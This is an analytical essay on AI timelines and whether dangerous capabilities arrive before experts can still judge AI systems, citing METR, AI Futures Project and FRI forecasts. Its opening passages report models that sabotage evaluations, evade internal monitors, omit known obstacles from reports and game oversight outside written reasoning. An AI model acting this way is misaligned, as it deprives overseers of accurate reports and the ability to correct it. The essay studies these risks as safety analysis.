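In the passages Zvi quotes, OpenAI describes how a model could alter the results of an evaluation, produce unsuitable training data or give researchers misleading accounts of experiments. It warns that these actions may look like ordinary work and do no immediate harm, but could weaken the safety measures for later models. Measuring the pace of progress would not reveal the problem, and a model that made a safety test easier to pass might even speed up development.

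Recent models could make such contributions harder to catch. When OpenAI asked GPT-6 Astra to carry out certain sabotage tasks, the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors, and GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading them in some tests. Both GPT-6.2 models were also more likely than their predecessor to omit known obstacles from reports on their work. Even if the omissions are not meant to deceive, a reviewer who has time to read only the report would miss those obstacles.

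OpenAI also looks for what it calls oversight gaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded and then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. The company looks for this only in the model's written reasoning, so it would miss a model that did this without writing its reasoning down.

Experts could still judge the models' work when OpenAI declared that the High threshold had been crossed. The tests had checkable scores, and a few months earlier the people best placed to judge open-ended research had found the agents' work inadequate. At the next stage, a company has to decide how close it is to full automation or to a lasting change in the pace of research, and models are doing more of the rating. If their ratings drifted, the company might find out late, and outsiders even later.

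Outsiders cannot easily repeat the measurements either. Fortune (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who say that OpenAI does not always properly explain in the GPT-6 Astra system card how it ran its evaluations. OpenAI did not give the number of questions in an internal test of how often the model makes things up. It also corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions 19 days after publishing them, because it had configured the tests wrongly. Other researchers might catch a similar error in a public test, but they have no access to the staff records and internal experiments that a company uses to estimate its pace of research.

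## What forecasters expect and how earlier forecasts fared

Forecasters who publish dates for AI progress mostly ask when systems will gain a particular ability. The forecasts below give no date for J, the point at which experts can no longer judge a dangerous system, so none of them directly predicts whether T comes first. For example, *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, a forecast posted online, gives a median date of late 2025 for AI systems that can help novices acquire and deploy biological weapons. This is a forecast of T, and inferring the order from it would also require a date for J.

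One can still infer an order by using one milestone in place of T and a later one in place of J, but two median dates do not give the probability that T comes first. Suppose a forecaster thinks T is equally likely to fall in 2027 or 2031, and J in 2029 or 2033. If both dates depend on whether progress is fast or slow overall, the two early dates go together, as do the late ones, and T always comes first. If the dates are independent, there is a 25% chance that T falls in 2031 and J in 2029, in which case experts lose the ability to judge systems two years before the systems become dangerous.

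### From automated coder to superintelligence

The most detailed sequence of milestones comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve themselves. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the forecasts behind that scenario, and the group has revised its dates several times since.

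| Milestone | A company has reached it when | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Medians from August 2026: November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Brendan Halstead), January 2030 (Eli Lifland) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | it would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI | November 2026: likely in 2027, according to all the authors |
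| Top-expert-dominating AI | its AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | November 2026: 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Superintelligence | its AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | December 2025 model: July 2034 |

The forecasts in the table were made in different months, which is why the coder seems to arrive after the researcher. The August forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and the November ones assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

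Forecast dates have moved earlier, and the gaps between stages have shrunk. 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* gives May 2031 as the December 2025 model's central date for the automated coder, 38 months before superintelligence. In November 2026 the authors thought there was about an even chance that AI would pass the superhuman researcher stage and outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. They also cite a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which puts superintelligence about a year away if software improvements alone can keep accelerating progress.

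Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain a simple way of dating the automated coder. Let s be the factor by which AI speeds up coding today, and assume that s − 1 doubles every D months. If a company has an automated coder once the speed-up reaches S, that will happen after

D × log₂((S − 1) / (s − 1)) months.

Kokotajlo's central estimates were s = 2, D = 5 and S = 20. These give 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. But nobody knows today's speed-up, s, very precisely. METR measured it at between 1.04 and 1.2, though it thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff put it at about 4 in a survey. With Kokotajlo's other estimates unchanged, a speed-up of 4 would bring the automated coder forward to September 2027, and one of 1.04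 would delay it until spring 2030.

### The METR report of November 2026

The forecasts changed abruptly after METR published a report on Anthropic on November 5. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and estimated that it was making progress about twice as fast as in previous years, measured by scores on well-specified tests. They would not have been surprised by any factor from 1.3 to 3, and they guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

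Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone has sped up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of this happening by November. Their simple extrapolations now put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. In the runs of their full model that match the 1.7 speed-up, the median arrival date is February 2027. The median is later if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because AI's contribution would then have grown more slowly than it does in most of the runs that match 1.7.

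Others were surprised too. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But Zvi thinks people should have revised their forecasts months earlier, because OpenAI and Anthropic were already describing a rapid pace. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and says he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

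Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the evidence was proprietary and could have helped competitors. He agreed with many of the report's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research.

The report also bears on T. In September, Anthropic had not found the sustained doubling of pace that would cross its threshold for AI research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that on her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have crossed that threshold. The central estimate of AI's contribution is 1.7, somewhat short of a doubling, and METR's range for the overall pace extends well below and well above a doubling. Four specialists with unusual access could therefore show that progress had probably accelerated, but could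 not determine with much confidence whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold.

### Later dates, a target and a warning

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Its panel gave much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026. The median year for artificial general intelligence was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters. Both dates assume it arrives before 2100, which the experts gave a median chance of 80%. FRI's definition requires a system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. That is less demanding than matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which Lifland and colleagues think could well happen before 2028. The panel answered in April and May, before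 METR's report, but a disagreement of more than twenty years is too large for one report to explain.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Meeting that target depends on the research going well and on OpenAI not pausing for long. When Sam Altman announced it in October 2025, he called it an internal goal and said the company might totally fail to reach it, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026).

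*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper from September 2026, asks what would follow if automated research set off a period of extremely fast progress. Its authors come from universities and rival companies, and include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. According to the magazine Exame, the paper reports that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could, by mid-2028, automate research projects that last months. This date assumes that recent trends continue.

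The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the trends themselves. Researchers usually measure time horizons on tasks that a computer can grade, and Naam argues that this selects for tidier tasks than those in real jobs. He instead uses internal OpenAI data on research tasks that its agents completed with 80% success. Between June and October 2026, the length of those tasks grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's measurements would predict. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable detail, so his evidence does not directly contradict METR's findings on Anthropic's models.

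If Naam is right, systems will take longer to automate AI research, and experts will probably be able to judge them for longer. In cyber offence, where OpenAI has already declared the threshold crossed, slower progress from here would lengthen the time between crossing it and exceeding expert judgment. The claim that AI crosses risk thresholds first would be strongest if AI has become dangerous at tasks with checkable results but is still slow to master messier ones.

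### What the milestones imply about the order

Estimating a lead from these forecasts requires assuming that a system crosses the risk threshold by the time it reaches the earlier milestone, and that experts can judge the system until it reaches the later one.

For cyber offence, the first assumption is unnecessary, because OpenAI declared the threshold crossed on September 1, 2026. Assuming experts can judge attacks until AI outperforms top experts at virtually everything, the lead is 16 months if that happens at the end of 2027 and more than 23 years if it takes until 2050. The lead therefore depends far more on the choice of forecast than on the exact date of the crossing.

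On the AI Futures Project's dates, automated AI research has a much shorter lead over AI that surpasses top experts in general. One part of Anthropic's threshold, AI replacing all of the company's research staff at competitive cost, should be met at around the time the superhuman AI researcher arrives. The simplest of the group's extrapolations dates the superhuman AI researcher to July or September 2027, depending on how it treats uncertainty. If AI overtakes top experts in general at the end of 2027, the lead is three to six months. This figure is rough because the group gives a probability that AI will overtake them before 2028, not a single date.

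The assumption about experts could be wrong in either direction. A superhuman AI researcher is by definition more useful to a company than the best human researchers, so people in that field might lose the ability to judge its work long before AI overtakes experts in every other field. In cyber offence, experts may still be able to confirm a successful attack after AI has surpassed them at everything.

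The order of the milestones is also no evidence for the ordering claim. AI research is cognitive work, so a system that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks can almost certainly do AI research. The researcher milestone therefore has to come before the general one or at the same time. Only the length of the gap is a prediction, and the gap between two levels of ability need not match the gap between when AI systems become dangerous and when expert judgment fails.

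### How earlier forecasts fared

For the 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risks of more capable language models. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

The median forecaster expected AI to match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test after 2030. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) and SecureBio then ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched that team by April 2025. The median forecast was at least five years too late, and o3 had already matched the team when FRI published the forecast.

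The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained several abilities, including this one. The experts thought the ability would matter a good deal but misjudged when it would arrive. They expected safeguards on models, combined with mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, to bring the risk back down to 0.4%.

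Forecasters, however, overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares forecasts with the results of a trial by Hong and colleagues. The median forecaster expected 12% of novices to complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI as well. In the trial, about 7% completed them with the internet alone and about 5% with AI as well. Superforecasters were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity and virology. After learning the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028.

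These errors are compatible, because systems that scored well on the test did not necessarily help beginners much. Whether the biological threshold arrived early depends on what counts as crossing it. AI systems crossed it at least five years before the median forecast if the measure is the virology test, but there is no sign that they had crossed it by mid-2025 if the measure is novices' success in the laboratory.

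Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress in cyber offence. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened this estimate to 4.7 months. Task length grows 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster one. AISI had also wrongly expected that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy.

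Lyptus Research found a similar acceleration with different tests, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. It tested ten security professionals to establish how long the tasks take people, and found that AI offensive cyber capabilities had a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

A doubling time gives a date for T only if we also know how long a task a dangerous system must be able to complete. AISI acknowledges that its evidence does not show "when AI will reach specific capability thresholds", as quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. But a shorter doubling time shortens the lead. If expert judgment fails two doublings after the threshold, the lead is 16 months at AISI's first estimate of the doubling time and 9.4 months at its second.

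The AI Futures Project has erred in both directions. Its December 2025 model put full automation of coding 3–5 years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because AI agents had improved at coding faster than they expected. They also moved Lifland's median from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August they judged that AI was progressing 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, and in November they judged that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario. These quick revisions suggest that the group responds to evidence, but they are also a reason not to treat its latest medians as settled.

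### Why an early threshold may not mean a longer lead

The virology forecasts may support the ordering claim, but only if J stays where it was. Dangerous abilities that arrive earlier than expected would then be more likely to arrive while experts can still judge them.

Suppose that in 2025 someone expected T at the start of 2031 and J at the start of 2034, a lead of three years. T then arrives at the start of 2026, five years early. The lead grows to eight years if the date of J is unchanged, stays at three if J also comes five years early, and disappears if J comes eight years early.

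The effect on J depends on why T was early. If AI progress speeds up generally, both dates come sooner and the lead shortens. If only the dangerous skill improves faster than expected, T comes sooner and J stays the same, which is the favourable case. J can also come sooner while T stays the same. For example, GPT-6 Astra is skilled at solving problems without written reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read and could bring J forward without making the model any better at biology.

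We can't tell which of these has happened by comparing J with earlier forecasts, because the forecasters gave no date for J. The closest thing to such a forecast may be research on whether people will be able to keep supervising AI. In May 2026, AISI published a report on how well current oversight methods would work with more capable models and how those methods could deteriorate.

Another possibility is that T came no earlier than it should have and people had not looked. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that when SecureBio built its virology test, it found that models had begun to surpass experts a year before. Virologists had been able to write and mark such questions all along, so their judgment had not failed, but for a year nobody had used it to make this comparison. A forecaster who is wrong about what models can already do may also be wrong about how much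 time experts have left.

### All three domains at once

Whether AI systems cross critical risk thresholds before they exceed expert judgment has so far been a separate question in each domain, but the claim that they do may need to hold in all of them. If it holds in cyber offence and biology but fails in AI research, experts could lose the ability to judge the systems that are building the next generation of AI.

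Suppose, for illustration, that the claim has a 90% chance of holding in each of the three domains. It then has a 10% chance of failing in each. If the failures never coincide, the chance of at least one is 30%, and the claim holds everywhere with probability 0.7. If they always coincide, the chance of any failure is only 10%, and the claim holds everywhere with probability 0.9. If the domains are independent, the probability is

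0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73.

The domains are probably not independent, because faster AI research would probably speed up progress in the other two. Suppose there is a 5% chance of an acceleration so abrupt that expert judgment fails first in every domain, and that the domains are otherwise independent. If the claim has a 90% chance of holding in each domain overall, its chance in each domain without such an acceleration is 0.9 / 0.95, or about 0.947. The chance that it holds in all three is then 0.95 × 0.947³, or about 0.81.

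That is better than 0.73, but the dependence makes it much more likely that the claim fails in all three domains, which is the worst outcome. The chance of this is 0.1³, or one in a thousand, if the domains are independent, and slightly over one in twenty if there is a 5% chance of a common cause.

The evidence also gives no reason to assign the claim the same probability in every domain. Someone might put it at 0.95 for cyber offence, 0.8 for biology and 0.6 for AI research. The probability that the claim holds in all three would then be between 0.35 and 0.6, or 0.46 if the domains were independent. Near certainty about cyber offence would barely raise this joint probability, because it cannot exceed the probability for the least likely domain.
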